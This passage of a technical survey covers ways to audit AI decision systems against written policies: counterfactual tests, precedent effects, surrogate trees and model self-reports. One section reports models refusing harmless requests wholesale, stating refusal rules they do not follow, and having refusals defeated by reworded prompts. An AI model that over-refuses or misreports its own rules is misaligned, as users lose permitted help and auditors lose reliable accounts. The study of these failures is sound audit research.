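- 0.091 between two rewrites in the same style, written by different models
- 0.092 between two rewrites in different styles, also written by different models

Rewording the complaint in the same style moved the output almost as far as changing the style did, so an auditor who compared only different styles might have wrongly attributed the whole 0.092 to style. Style did have a small systematic effect. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, but every gap in the rate of monetary remedies was below half a percentage point on new complaints. The systems did respond to changes in the text, since edits to relevant facts moved their decisions at least 49 times as much as style did.

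Any pair of calls that differ in one condition needs at least a comparison with repeated identical calls. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested how much changing the policy text shifted the probabilities that language models reported when reviewing code. For a DeepSeek model the shift was 0.174, but identical calls already differed by 0.154, so the policy text had little or no detectable effect. For a Mistral model the shift was 0.114 and identical calls differed by only 0.046, which is a clear difference. The DeepSeek model therefore responded less to the policy, even though its raw shift was larger.

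Repeating calls can also show that an error is systematic. *Confidently Wrong* took the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed and reran each one ten times, and the model got none of the 70 repeats right. But by April 2026, the model under the same name answered most of those cases correctly, and the error rate had fallen from 10% to 1.5%. An auditor should therefore run both halves of a pair on the same day and date the results. Priest reran a sample of GPT-4o-mini's decisions days later, and 97.2% matched.

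### Past cases as a hidden factor

Some systems show the model similar past decisions alongside the policy and the new request, to keep decisions consistent. Each past case contains facts and a recorded decision. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) varies these separately. The study uses paraphrases of nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Airbnb's rebooking policy and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. Its instructions told the model to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts of the request.

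One of the researchers wrote 310 candidate requests, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each four times without past cases. The 65 it approved one to three times became the test requests. For each, the researcher wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, three that the policy seemed to favour approving and three it seemed to favour denying. The model then received three near-copies of one kind, with all three recorded as APPROVE, all three recorded as DENY, or no decisions recorded.

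In one example, a customer asks Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the advertised cooperative mode. The policy guarantees refunds only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and other requests go to discretionary review. When shown three similar cases recorded as DENY, DeepSeek did not approve the refund in any of six tries. When Yao and colleagues changed only the recorded decisions to APPROVE, it approved the refund all six times.

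The table gives approval rates over all 65 requests, with six tries each. Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

| Facts of the past cases | Recorded as DENY | No recorded decision | Recorded as APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Deniable | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

Switching the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points on average (95% interval 31.3 to 52.0). Without recorded decisions, the facts had the opposite effect, and past cases with approvable facts led to 26.2 points fewer approvals than past cases with deniable facts (12.8 to 40.0). A test that swapped whole past cases would have largely missed these two effects, because it would have shown a difference of only 15 points between the approval rates for correctly recorded approvals (44.1%) and correctly recorded denials (28.7%).

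The pattern also appears in models other than DeepSeek. On the same requests, the recorded decisions moved GPT-5.6 Luna by 32.7 points, and the facts moved it by 21.0 points in the opposite direction. On six invented policies, the recorded decisions moved DeepSeek by 53.7 points, Luna by 31.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 30.9.

Yao and colleagues suggest that a request looks weaker next to stronger ones. For example, three hours of play stands out beside past cases with less than two. That could be a sensible correction if the comparison reveals a requirement that the request fails. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. They agreed on approval for 19, denial for 20 and insufficient information for one. A correction should mainly affect the requests that people would deny, but the facts of approvable past cases pushed DeepSeek away from approval by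 24.6 points where people chose approval and 23.3 points where they chose denial. On the requests that people would approve, this moved DeepSeek away from the human answer. With so few requests, the two effects could still differ by up to about 25 points in either direction.

The annotators had no option for "the policy permits either decision", so their agreement on a decision doesn't show that the policy required it. Many of these requests, like the Steam refund, may be discretionary, in which case neither decision breaches the policy. But the model still uses a factor that the written criteria don't mention, and the outcome depends on which past cases the system happens to retrieve.

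Recorded decisions had much less effect when the past cases were less similar to the new request. Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with ones written for a different request under the same policy. Switching the recorded decisions then moved DeepSeek by 9.0 points (0.0 to 16.5), compared with 42.7 for near-copies in the same run. The effect of the facts fell less, from 29.0 points to 22.3. A real database may rarely contain three near-copies of a new request, so 41.7 points is probably more than most deployed systems would show. The study did not test past cases retrieved from a real stream of requests.

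Choosing close calls also limits the result, because those decisions are the easiest to change. Yao and colleagues tested 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Recorded decisions moved these by 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 for the close calls in the same test, and the effect narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set in advance. But only the close calls had near-copies of their own, so this test used past cases written for other requests and doesn't show how far near-copies would move DeepSeek on clear cases. Near-copies might move it substantially, since their recorded decisions moved Luna by 27.2 points on the 45 requests that it had decided the same way in all six tries without past cases.

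The evidence is inconclusive for cases with a provably correct answer. On 24 requests that can be settled with one step of arithmetic, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly recorded past cases, and 81.2% with the recorded decisions reversed. The interval for the difference between correct and reversed decisions includes zero.

Yao and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a model decides each retrieved case afresh before the system shows it. When a quarter of the stored decisions were reversed at random, the remedy reduced their main measure of the resulting shift by 31–50%, less than the planned 70%. That measure also includes the checking model's own mistakes. When they measured only the shift towards the reversed decisions, the remedy removed most of it.

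An auditor should test the whole system, including the retrieval of past cases. Changing a fact in a request may also change which past cases the system retrieves, and the decision may change for that reason alone. The auditor can hold the past cases fixed to isolate the model's response to the fact, but needs to leave retrieval on to measure what would happen to a real applicant.

### Factors and combinations that escape the tests

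Dedicated sets and counterfactual pairs test only the facts that somebody thought to vary. The policy lists the conditions to check, but not the other things that might influence a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports an investigation in which an odd factor, the names of two parameters, affected whether a model misstated the range of a function. Renaming them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed the behaviour. Other edits that had seemed worth testing had little effect. An auditor who relies on intuition can therefore miss factors that matter and waste effort on ones that don't.

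Drawing the remaining facts at random offers some protection. Suppose a model applies a pension age of 70 to claimants from one district, who make up 2% of the test claims. Between the ages of 65 and 69, the line for men would be at 0.98 instead of 1. On a plot this looks like noise, but a list of the wrongly refused claimants would show that they all live in that district. This works only if the test claims include addresses.

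The dedicated sets for the hospital-visit benefit also don't test combinations of failed conditions, because each claimant fails at most one. A model that correctly refused each single failure but granted claims that failed on both capital and contributions would pass all six sets. Steging and colleagues could test all 1,024 cases under the Dutch rules, but the benefit's twelve relevant facts allow about 52 billion different claims.

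An auditor can still test every combination of the policy's own conditions. Six conditions, each met or not met, make 64 patterns, and the auditor can generate a few hundred claims for each. This doesn't work once facts outside the policy are included, because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of patterns, and 30 such facts make more than a billion. Testing the 30 facts two at a time requires only 435 pairs, but it can miss a rule that depends on three facts together, such as a higher pension age for divorced men in one district.

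## Recovering the rule as weights, trees or rule lists

A dedicated test set covers one condition, which someone has to think of first. An auditor can also vary all the facts at once, record the model's decision in each case, and fit a readable description to the results, such as a set of weights, a decision tree or a list of rules. The description can include any fact in the data, even one that isn't in the policy, and the auditor can compare it with the policy clause by clause. However, a short description can match nearly all of the model's decisions and still leave out a condition that the model applies. If the policy requires that condition, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

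### Weights, from human judges to language models

Psychologists have recovered rules from human judges in this way since the 1950s, under the name policy capturing. The researcher shows a judge, such as a doctor, many cases described by the same few facts, and then finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

*Y* = β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + … + βₖ*X*ₖ + ε.

Here *Y* is the judgment and the *X*s are the facts. Each weight β is the change in the judgment when its fact rises by one unit and the others stay the same, and ε is the part of the judgment that the weighted sum does not explain.

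The equation usually fits people's judgments well. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results on 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and found an average correlation of 0.80 between people's judgments and the weighted sum. The weighted sum also predicted the true outcome better than the people it came from (an average correlation of 0.64, against 0.55), because people apply their own weights inconsistently. This is a small concern for an auditor, since a recovered rule can follow the policy more closely than the actual decisions do when the regression has moved the erratic errors into ε.

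Weights are also harder to interpret when the facts are correlated, as age and contribution record are in most real claims. The usual measures of a fact's importance then often disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the plain regression weight, on the grounds that it does not depend on how the facts are correlated. An auditor who invents the cases can avoid the problem by drawing each fact independently.

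Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, applied the method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions that are now old. They generated 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants, described by nine facts such as education, profession and country of origin. Each model had to play a US immigration officer and choose which of the two to admit. Mao and Zhao gave each applicant a score *s*, which is the weighted sum of the facts, and fitted the weights so that

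P(model chooses applicant 1) = e^*s*₁ ÷ (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂)

matched the choices as well as possible. They also fitted the same equation to an earlier experiment with human participants. Some of the weights were:

| Comparison | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man rather than woman | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| College degree rather than two years of college | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Contract with a US employer rather than plans to look for work | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
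| From Iraq rather than India | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

If two applicants differ only in sex, a gap of 0.52 means that GPT-4 chooses the woman 63% of the time. GPT-4's weight for sex is four times the human one, but this doesn't show that sex mattered four times as much in its choices relative to other facts. Inconsistent choices shrink all the weights in this kind of equation, and the people were probably less consistent than GPT-4, partly because the data pools many of them. It is safer to compare the ratios between weights in the same equation. For both GPT-4 and the people, being a woman counted in an applicant's favor about as much as finishing a degree.

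In Mao and Zhao's estimates for GPT-4, five of the nine country weights differ significantly from India's at the 5% level. Mao and Zhao nevertheless conclude that nationality was not a major factor for the models, because most of the country weights were not statistically significant. The weight for Iraq has the opposite sign from the human one, which inconsistency cannot explain. It is unclear whether any of this is a divergence, because the instructions contained no admission policy.

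The equation has 41 weights, one for each value of a fact apart from a baseline value, and it assumes that the facts never interact. Mao and Zhao note this limitation, and they had some reason to doubt the assumption. When they asked GPT-3.5 about an applicant fleeing persecution, it treated many earlier visits to the US as a reason to doubt the claim. A single weight for earlier visits averages this effect over applicants with every kind of reason for coming. Adding a weight for every pair of values would capture the interaction, but there would be 708 more weights to estimate and read.

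### Why a weight cannot express an exception

A weight gives a fact the same effect in every case, whereas an exception matters only when there is something for it to excuse. Take again the rule in which C overrides the exception B:

grant = A and (not B or C).

Suppose a model follows this rule perfectly, and each fact is true in half the test cases, independently of the others. Regressing the decisions on the three facts, with 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal, gives

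score = 0.75A − 0.25B + 0.25C.

C changes the decision only when A and B both hold, which is a quarter of the cases. Its weight of 0.25 is the average of a full effect in that quarter and no effect in the rest. The weights therefore make C look like a small advantage for every claimant.

In this example the weights still produce the right decisions if the auditor adds a cutoff and grants every claim that scores above 0.6. The exception is in the numbers, but they don't read as one. With two routes to a benefit, each with its own exception, even that fails. Suppose the rule is

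grant = (A and not E) or (B and not F),

and consider four claimants for whom exactly two facts hold. The policy grants the claims with A and F and with B and E, and refuses those with A and E and with B and F. Under any set of weights, the two granted claims have the same total score as the two refused ones, since each pair contains A, B, E and F once. The granted claims therefore can't both score above a cutoff while the refused ones both score below it.

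Weights recover the distance condition of the hospital-visit benefit worst, because the effect of distance reverses with the type of patient. If the two types are equally common and the distances are spread evenly, the opposite effects cancel, and both distance and patient type get a weight of about zero. A model that applies the condition perfectly then has the same relative weights as one that ignores it. The auditor can add a term for the combination of distance and patient type, but has to suspect the interaction first, and the policy text helps only with the interactions it contains.

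### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, published in 2016 and 2017, are widely used to calculate weights for one decision at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's decision on each copy, and fits a weighted sum in which copies closer to the original count for more. The weights describe the model's behaviour around that case and may be quite different for another case.

SHAP divides the outcome among the facts. It starts with the model's average decision over a set of background cases, then fixes the facts at the claimant's values one at a time and credits each fact with the resulting change in the average. Because that change depends on which facts are already fixed, SHAP averages it over all possible orders, or estimates that average if there are too many. The credits always add up to the difference between the claimant's decision and the average decision.

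For the rule with A, B and C, the average decision is 0.375. A claimant for whom all three facts hold gets a grant, so the method divides the remaining 0.625 among the facts, giving +0.42 to A, −0.08 to B and +0.29 to C. A claimant for whom A and C hold but B does not would qualify even without C. C still gets +0.08, because in some of the orders the method fixes C before B. An auditor who compared the two claimants might notice that C matters much more when B is present. But neither list of credits shows that C overrides B, and the auditor would have to compare many claimants to work that out.

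### Growing a tree by querying the model

A decision tree or rule list can represent exceptions directly. When an auditor fits one to a model's decisions, it is called a surrogate. In the basic procedure, the auditor draws a set of cases, runs the model on them, fits the tree to the model's decisions, checks the tree against the model on new cases, and compares it with the policy. The decisions must come from the model, because a tree fitted to officials' past decisions describes how the officials decided.

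Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data. Each test in the tree splits the cases, so the lower branches rest on a handful of them. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this with an algorithm called TREPAN, which takes advantage of the fact that a trained network will decide as many invented cases as anybody wants. It works as follows:

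1. Run the training cases through the network and label each one with the network's decision.
2. Choose the branch where there is most to gain. TREPAN ranks branches by the share of cases that reach them, multiplied by the share of those cases that the tree currently gets wrong.
3. If fewer than 1,000 cases have reached the branch, invent more. TREPAN draws each fact at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests that lead to the branch, and queries the network for the decisions.
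4. Find the single test that best separates the network's grants from its refusals, then try to improve it by adding further facts.
5. Split the branch. A new branch needs no further tests once TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of its cases get the same decision.
6. Repeat until no branch needs splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

The added facts in step 4 take the form "at least *m* of these *n* statements are true". This form suits policies. For example, the contributions condition requires contributions in at least four of the last five years. A list of ordinary rules needs ten rules to express this, one for each pair of years that a claimant could have missed.

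Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks trained for four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. TREPAN's trees gave the same answer as the network in 86–96% of test cases. Agreement of 86% would be too low for most audits, since the tree differs from the network on about one decision in seven. The trees were also small. For finding protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests on average, compared with 155 in the tree a standard program produced when trained directly on the data. Researchers have since used related methods on credit models and text classifiers.

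### Fidelity, and what a guarantee covers

The share of cases in which a surrogate *h* gives the same decision as the model *f* is its fidelity. On a set of cases *E*,

fidelity = (number of cases *x* in *E* with *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) ÷ (number of cases in *E*).

The cases in *E* must not be ones used to grow the tree, because a tree can fit those very closely by picking up chance patterns in them. Even on new cases, fidelity, like accuracy, barely falls when the tree and the model disagree about a rare group.

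There is a mathematical guarantee for fidelity, known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Suppose a tree disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of all cases. The chance that it nevertheless matches the model on *m* randomly drawn cases is below (1 − ε)^*m*. If there are *H* possible trees, the chance that any tree this bad matches on all *m* cases is below *H*(1 − ε)^*m*. To push that chance below δ, it is enough to draw

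*m* ≥ (1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ)

cases. A tree that matches the model on all of them then has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ. The number of trees enters only through its logarithm, so even an enormous *H* needs few cases.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to trees that get a few of the *m* cases wrong, and applied it to four BERT-family language models, an older type that fills in missing words. The models completed sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" with "he" or "she". Occupation mattered more than birth period or location. Half of the most frequent rules in the trees were "nurse → she", and the next most common linked industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he".

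The guarantee in this study was loose, with 90% confidence that a tree disagreed with the model on at most 20% of sentences. Establishing this required 124 to 546 sentences, depending on the size of the tree and the number of permitted errors. Only 360 different sentences were possible, so querying the model on all of them would have given the exact fidelity. This kind of guarantee is much more useful for a real benefit or loan policy, which has billions of possible cases. But it holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the sample, so a sample of ordinary claims supports a guarantee only for ordinary claims.

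### A false alarm about a compliant model

Suppose an auditor examines a model that applies all six conditions of the hospital-visit benefit perfectly. The auditor draws 2,400 ordinary claims, queries the model, and fits a tree that tests contributions, spouse, absence and capital but not age or distance. If, as Bench-Capon assumes, a random claimant fails any given condition half the time, the tree disagrees with the model on only 25 claims, a fidelity of 99.0%. The auditor wrongly concludes that the model ignores both the pension age and the distance to the hospital.

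The same arithmetic explains the high accuracy of Bench-Capon's networks, except that here the tree is faulty rather than the network. A fidelity of 99% doesn't show whether the model applies both conditions or ignores them. If the model had ignored both, the same tree would have had a fidelity of 100%, and few auditors would take the missing one percentage point as evidence that the model is compliant. A PAC guarantee doesn't help either, because the tree would still satisfy a guarantee that it disagrees with the model on at most 2% of ordinary claims.

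Something very close to this happened in an experiment by Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*. They took 2,400 claims for the benefit, all decided correctly, and gave 70% of them to CN2, a standard program for learning rules. They weren't auditing a model, but correct decisions are exactly what a perfectly compliant model would have supplied. CN2 produced six rules for refusing a claim, and these were 99% accurate both on the claims it had learned from and on the remaining 30%. An auditor who took them for the model's effective rule would have reported several divergences:

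| Condition | What CN2 learned | False finding |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Refuse at 59 or below, and above 89 | Men qualify at 60, and nobody qualifies from 90 |
| Contributions | Refuse if two particular years are both missing | The other nine pairs of missing years don't matter |
| Spouse | Correct | None |
| Absence | Correct | None |
| Capital | Refuse above £2,900 | The limit is £100 too low |
| Distance | Nothing | The model ignores distance and patient type |

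The upper age limit is presumably a chance pattern among the refusals that the other rules did not explain. This error is awkward for an auditor because a model that really did refuse everyone over 89 would be a serious problem.

The rule for men is missing for a different reason. Every man between 60 and 65 in the data who failed on age also failed on something else, so no learning program could have discovered from those claims that men have to wait until 65. A correct set of rules would have scored no better than one that left out this requirement.

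Možina and colleagues then repaired the rules with a method that learns from reasons as well as decisions. Their program picked the claim it most often got wrong, and an expert explained the refusal, for example that the hospital was too far away for an in-patient. The program then had to learn rules that used that reason. After seven such explanations, it had found both distance rules, with the threshold slightly off, and five rules that together came close to the contribution condition. The upper age limit had disappeared. These changes raised accuracy on the test claims from 99% to 99.8%. The difference between men and women was still missing, because explaining a claim can't add a kind of claimant missing from the data.

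Inconsistent decisions make the problem worse. When Možina and colleagues replaced 5% of the training decisions with coin flips, CN2's accuracy on correctly decided claims fell from 99.5% to 96.4%. A language model that answers the same question differently each time has a similar effect on a surrogate. Querying each case several times and using the majority decision should remove most of this effect, but the auditor should report the inconsistency separately.

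### Sampling near the boundary

The false alarm arises because ordinary claims contain too few cases that would expose the tree's mistake. Refused claimants who fail only on age or distance lie just across the boundary between grant and refusal, where changing one or two facts reverses the decision. The fidelity of the four-condition tree drops quickly as their share rises:

| Cases used to measure fidelity | Fidelity to the compliant model |
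|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 99.0% |
| Claims that fail at most one condition | 83.3% |
| Claims in which only distance can fail | 50.0% |
| Claims in which only age can fail | 42.5% |

The last two rows use the dedicated sets of Steging and colleagues, on which the tree grants every claim. An auditor should therefore report fidelity on each condition's dedicated set as well as overall. Growing the tree on such cases also helps, because a program can only learn a test that makes a difference in the cases it learns from.

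TREPAN does part of this automatically. Among the ordinary claims, 1,225 meet the four conditions in the tree, and the compliant model grants 1,200 of them, or 98%. On those claims alone, the branch would pass TREPAN's 95% threshold and get no further tests. But TREPAN generates new claimants for the branch, drawing their age, sex, distance and patient type independently. The compliant model refuses more than half of these generated claimants, so the branch needs more tests.

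The right test for distance is still hard to find, because splitting on either distance or patient type alone doesn't help. TREPAN starts with the best single test, and at that point 52 irrelevant inputs look just as good as these two. It could use all 15 of its tests without ever combining distance and patient type.

The auditor can avoid this by giving the program ready-made facts based on the policy's conditions, such as "the distance is right for the patient type" or "contributions in at least four years". One test then covers a whole condition, and the tree stays small. The raw facts should remain available, because otherwise a model that uses a different distance limit, such as 40 miles, would appear to apply the policy's condition with some unexplained errors.

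Another way to get boundary cases is to search for them around individual decisions. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, do this with a method called LORE. They criticise LIME for altering cases at random, which may produce few copies with the opposite decision. LORE starts with 1,000 copies of the case and changes them over ten rounds, swapping some facts between copies and replacing others at random. In one half of the copies, it favours those that stay similar to the original and get the same decision. In the other half, it favours those that stay similar but get the opposite decision. It then fits a small decision tree to the final copies.

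The path that the original case takes through the tree gives the rule for its decision. The paths that lead to the opposite decision with the fewest changes to the case show what would have reversed it. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is that the model refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income up to 900, and one way to reverse the decision is an income above 900. An auditor can check both statements against a lending policy.

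For an eligible claimant of the hospital-visit benefit, the closest refused copies would mostly fail a single condition, and the ordinary claims lack such cases. However, the resulting rule is local, so it applies only to similar claimants. When run on the spouse of an in-patient, LORE should find that the hospital has to be within 50 miles. Finding the opposite requirement takes a second run, on the spouse of an out-patient. An auditor who wants the whole rule has to run the method on many different cases and combine the local rules.

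LORE's results also show why fidelity should be measured on new cases. On a set of German credit applications, the trees had an F1 score of 0.988 (where 1 is perfect) on the altered copies LORE had used to fit them. But they agreed with the model only 92.5% of the time on the applicant whose decision they were meant to explain. A single tree for all applicants agreed 88.0% of the time, so fitting a separate tree for each applicant helped, but by less than the scores on the copies suggest.

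### When several trees fit equally well

There are 15 ways to choose four conditions out of six. On Bench-Capon's assumption, each of the 15 resulting trees matches a compliant model on 99.0% of ordinary claims, and each would lead the auditor to report a different pair of missing conditions. The tree an auditor gets depends on the program and on chance features of the sample. HeRo's rules for this benefit left out contributions but included the distance rule for out-patients. CN2 found one contribution rule and nothing about distance, so two auditors using these programs on the same claims would have reported different breaches for the same compliant model.

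The auditor should therefore grow several trees, using different samples and different programs, and treat any condition that appears in only some of them as unsettled. The auditor can then query the model on cases where the trees disagree. If one tree tests distance and another doesn't, a suitable case is an out-patient's spouse who lives ten miles from the hospital and meets every other condition. A refusal rules out the tree without the distance test. As in a dedicated test set, the auditor should repeat the query with different values for the other facts.

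Agreement among the trees is weaker evidence than it looks, because programs that learn from the same claims tend to miss the same things. Možina and colleagues compared their method with HeRo and with Bench-Capon's neural network, and none of the three adequately captured the role of the claimant's sex. An auditor who saw three descriptions agree that men and women qualify at the same age might feel safe reporting it. Querying the model about a few men aged 60 to 64 who meet all the other conditions would show whether it grants their claims.

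## Asking the model what rule it follows

An auditor can get a language model to describe its own rule by asking a single question, whereas fitting a tree takes thousands of decisions. Asking takes the least work of any available method, and the answer is already in words, so it is easy to compare with the policy. But describing a rule is a separate task from deciding cases, and a model can do one well and the other badly.

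An auditor can ask for three things, and each needs its own score:

- **The rule.** "What do you require before you pay this benefit?" The auditor turns the answer into a formal rule and counts how often the model's decisions match it.
- **An explanation.** "Why did you refuse this claim?" The auditor checks whether people or models who read the explanation get better at predicting the model's decisions on similar claims.
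- **A prediction.** "Would you have granted the claim if the hospital were 40 miles away?" The auditor submits the changed claim and compares the decision with the prediction.

The decisions must come from new conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it. A model can also recite a policy from its instructions or training data. A model that ignores the distance condition of the hospital-visit benefit in its decisions might still list all six conditions, so a stated rule that matches the policy is weak evidence of compliance.

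### The April 2026 audit of stated safety rules

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, compared the safety rules that four models stated with what they did. The models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini, all of which newer models have since superseded. For each of 45 categories of potentially harmful request, such as surveillance or copyright infringement, Mittal asked each model when it refuses, when it complies, and whether the framing of a request makes a difference. A judge model then sorted the answers into four types:

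- Absolute: the model refuses every request in the category.
- Conditional: it refuses unless a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
- Adaptive: both conditions and framing, such as a fictional setting, change the response.
- Opaque: the answer is too vague to test, or the model declined to give one.

Mittal then sent each model 11,874 requests in new conversations, which makes 47,496 observations in all. The score for a category is

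consistency = (requests on which the model did what its rule predicts) ÷ (requests for which its rule makes a prediction),

and a model's overall score is the average over the categories in which it gave a usable rule. Llama scored 0.245, DeepSeek 0.294, GPT-4.1 0.545 and o4-mini 0.800. However, o4-mini gave no usable rule in 13 of the 45 categories, or 29%. Asked about hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that.

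A model's stated rule can mislead an auditor. For example, DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. If a platform's policy permitted such posts, an auditor who relied on the stated rule would wrongly report that the model violates the policy by refusing them. The question may have contributed to the mistake because it asked for a "safety policy" on the category, and Mittal acknowledges that the questions may push models towards absolute commitments.

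### What the consistency score measures

The harmful requests consist of 450 originals, ten per category, and 20 rewordings of each, for example in dialect, with misspellings or in Chinese. The 9,000 rewordings make up 76% of all the requests each model received, and the models refused them far less often than the originals:

| Model | Reported consistency | Originals refused | Rewordings refused |
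|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

Every type of usable rule predicts that the model will refuse the original requests, so the "originals refused" column shows roughly what the consistency score would be without the rewordings. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek would then be level. Including rewordings is fair, because a model that refuses a request in plain English but answers it in dialect has broken an absolute rule. But a score based mostly on rewordings measures how easily rewording defeats the model's refusals, more than how well the model describes its policy.

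Mittal also seems to have scored adaptive rules only on the original requests, but absolute and conditional rules on the rewordings too. GPT-4.1 stated adaptive rules in 32 categories and scored 0.636 on them. At that score, testing all 210 harmful requests in each category would produce about 2,450 contradictions, while testing only the ten originals would produce about 116. The paper attributes about 113 contradictions to mistaken statements about framing. On absolute and conditional rules, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.32, not far above DeepSeek and Llama, so much of its lead comes from stating that framing matters.

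The paper reports no contradictions for any model on XSTest, a test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, under which a model with an absolute rule should refuse even the safe prompts, and each one it answers counts as a contradiction. Llama stated absolute rules in 80% of the categories and refused only 36% of the XSTest prompts, so it must have answered at least 88 or so of the safe ones. Most likely the safe prompts were left out of the score. Mittal takes the zero as confirmation that the other contradictions are genuine, but it can't confirm this if the safe prompts weren't scored.

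A model can score well by refusing nearly everything if harmless requests don't count. The most consistent model, o4-mini, refused every prompt in OR-Bench, which Mittal describes as a set of harmless requests that look toxic. Mittal also counted a request as refused when the hosting provider's content filter blocked it before o4-mini could answer, so the model's score of 0.800 partly reflects the filter's decisions.

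A smaller flaw is that the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models, though Mittal calls it external to them. This probably did little harm, because GPT-4o assigned the same type as DeepSeek-V3.1 to 87% of the rules. Most of the disagreements were about o4-mini's rules, and GPT-4o classed more of those as opaque.

Even allowing for these objections, the stated rules don't match the behaviour, at least for DeepSeek and Llama. Both models' stated rules required absolute refusal in at least three quarters of the categories, but DeepSeek answered 34% of the original requests and Llama answered 44%.

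### Models trained on known weights

A cleaner test uses a rule that the researchers know exactly and the model can't guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between two condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and Macbeth always preferred the condo with the higher weighted sum. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so the models couldn't use common sense to guess his preferences.

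Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind them, as in policy capturing. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
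| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used the true weights of half the characters, and the scores come from the other half. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues cite a best result of about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights.

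These reports are informative, but not accurate enough to support an audit finding. If both sets of weights were roughly normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that almost a third of the reported weights had the wrong sign. At 0.75, nearly a quarter would. Training a model to report more accurately may also change the decisions under audit.

A model's reports can be much less accurate than this even when its decisions are good. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026), a follow-up, repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models and measured the reports during training. After 1,000 steps, the largest model's choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The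 smaller models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but their reports did not become accurate. In two of them the correlation was negative, so they tended to report favouring attributes that they counted against an option.

It isn't clear why the reports improve so late. Atkinson and colleagues found that the learned preferences moved to earlier layers of the network as the reports became accurate. They suggest that the parts of the model that produce words can only use information stored in early enough layers. This fits their finding that a mid-sized model reported more accurately when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. They also measured how much models relied on the same components for choosing and for reporting. This reliance was greater on average in models with accurate reports, but their scores overlapped too much with those of the other models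 for the measure to confirm that any single model's reports are accurate.

Some researchers doubt that accurate reports come from introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task didn't require access to internal states. Singh and colleagues say the trained-weights experiment had strong controls against this problem, but note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge instead of live monitoring.

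An auditor doesn't need to settle that question, since stored knowledge is just as useful if it is accurate. But the auditor can usefully copy the control by asking a different model to guess the rule. If that guess is as accurate as the self-report, asking the audited model added nothing.

### Explaining a decision

The best evidence in favour of self-reports concerns explanations of single decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or income from a short description of a person. Each model gave a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case, which differed in at most two facts, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation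 delivers:

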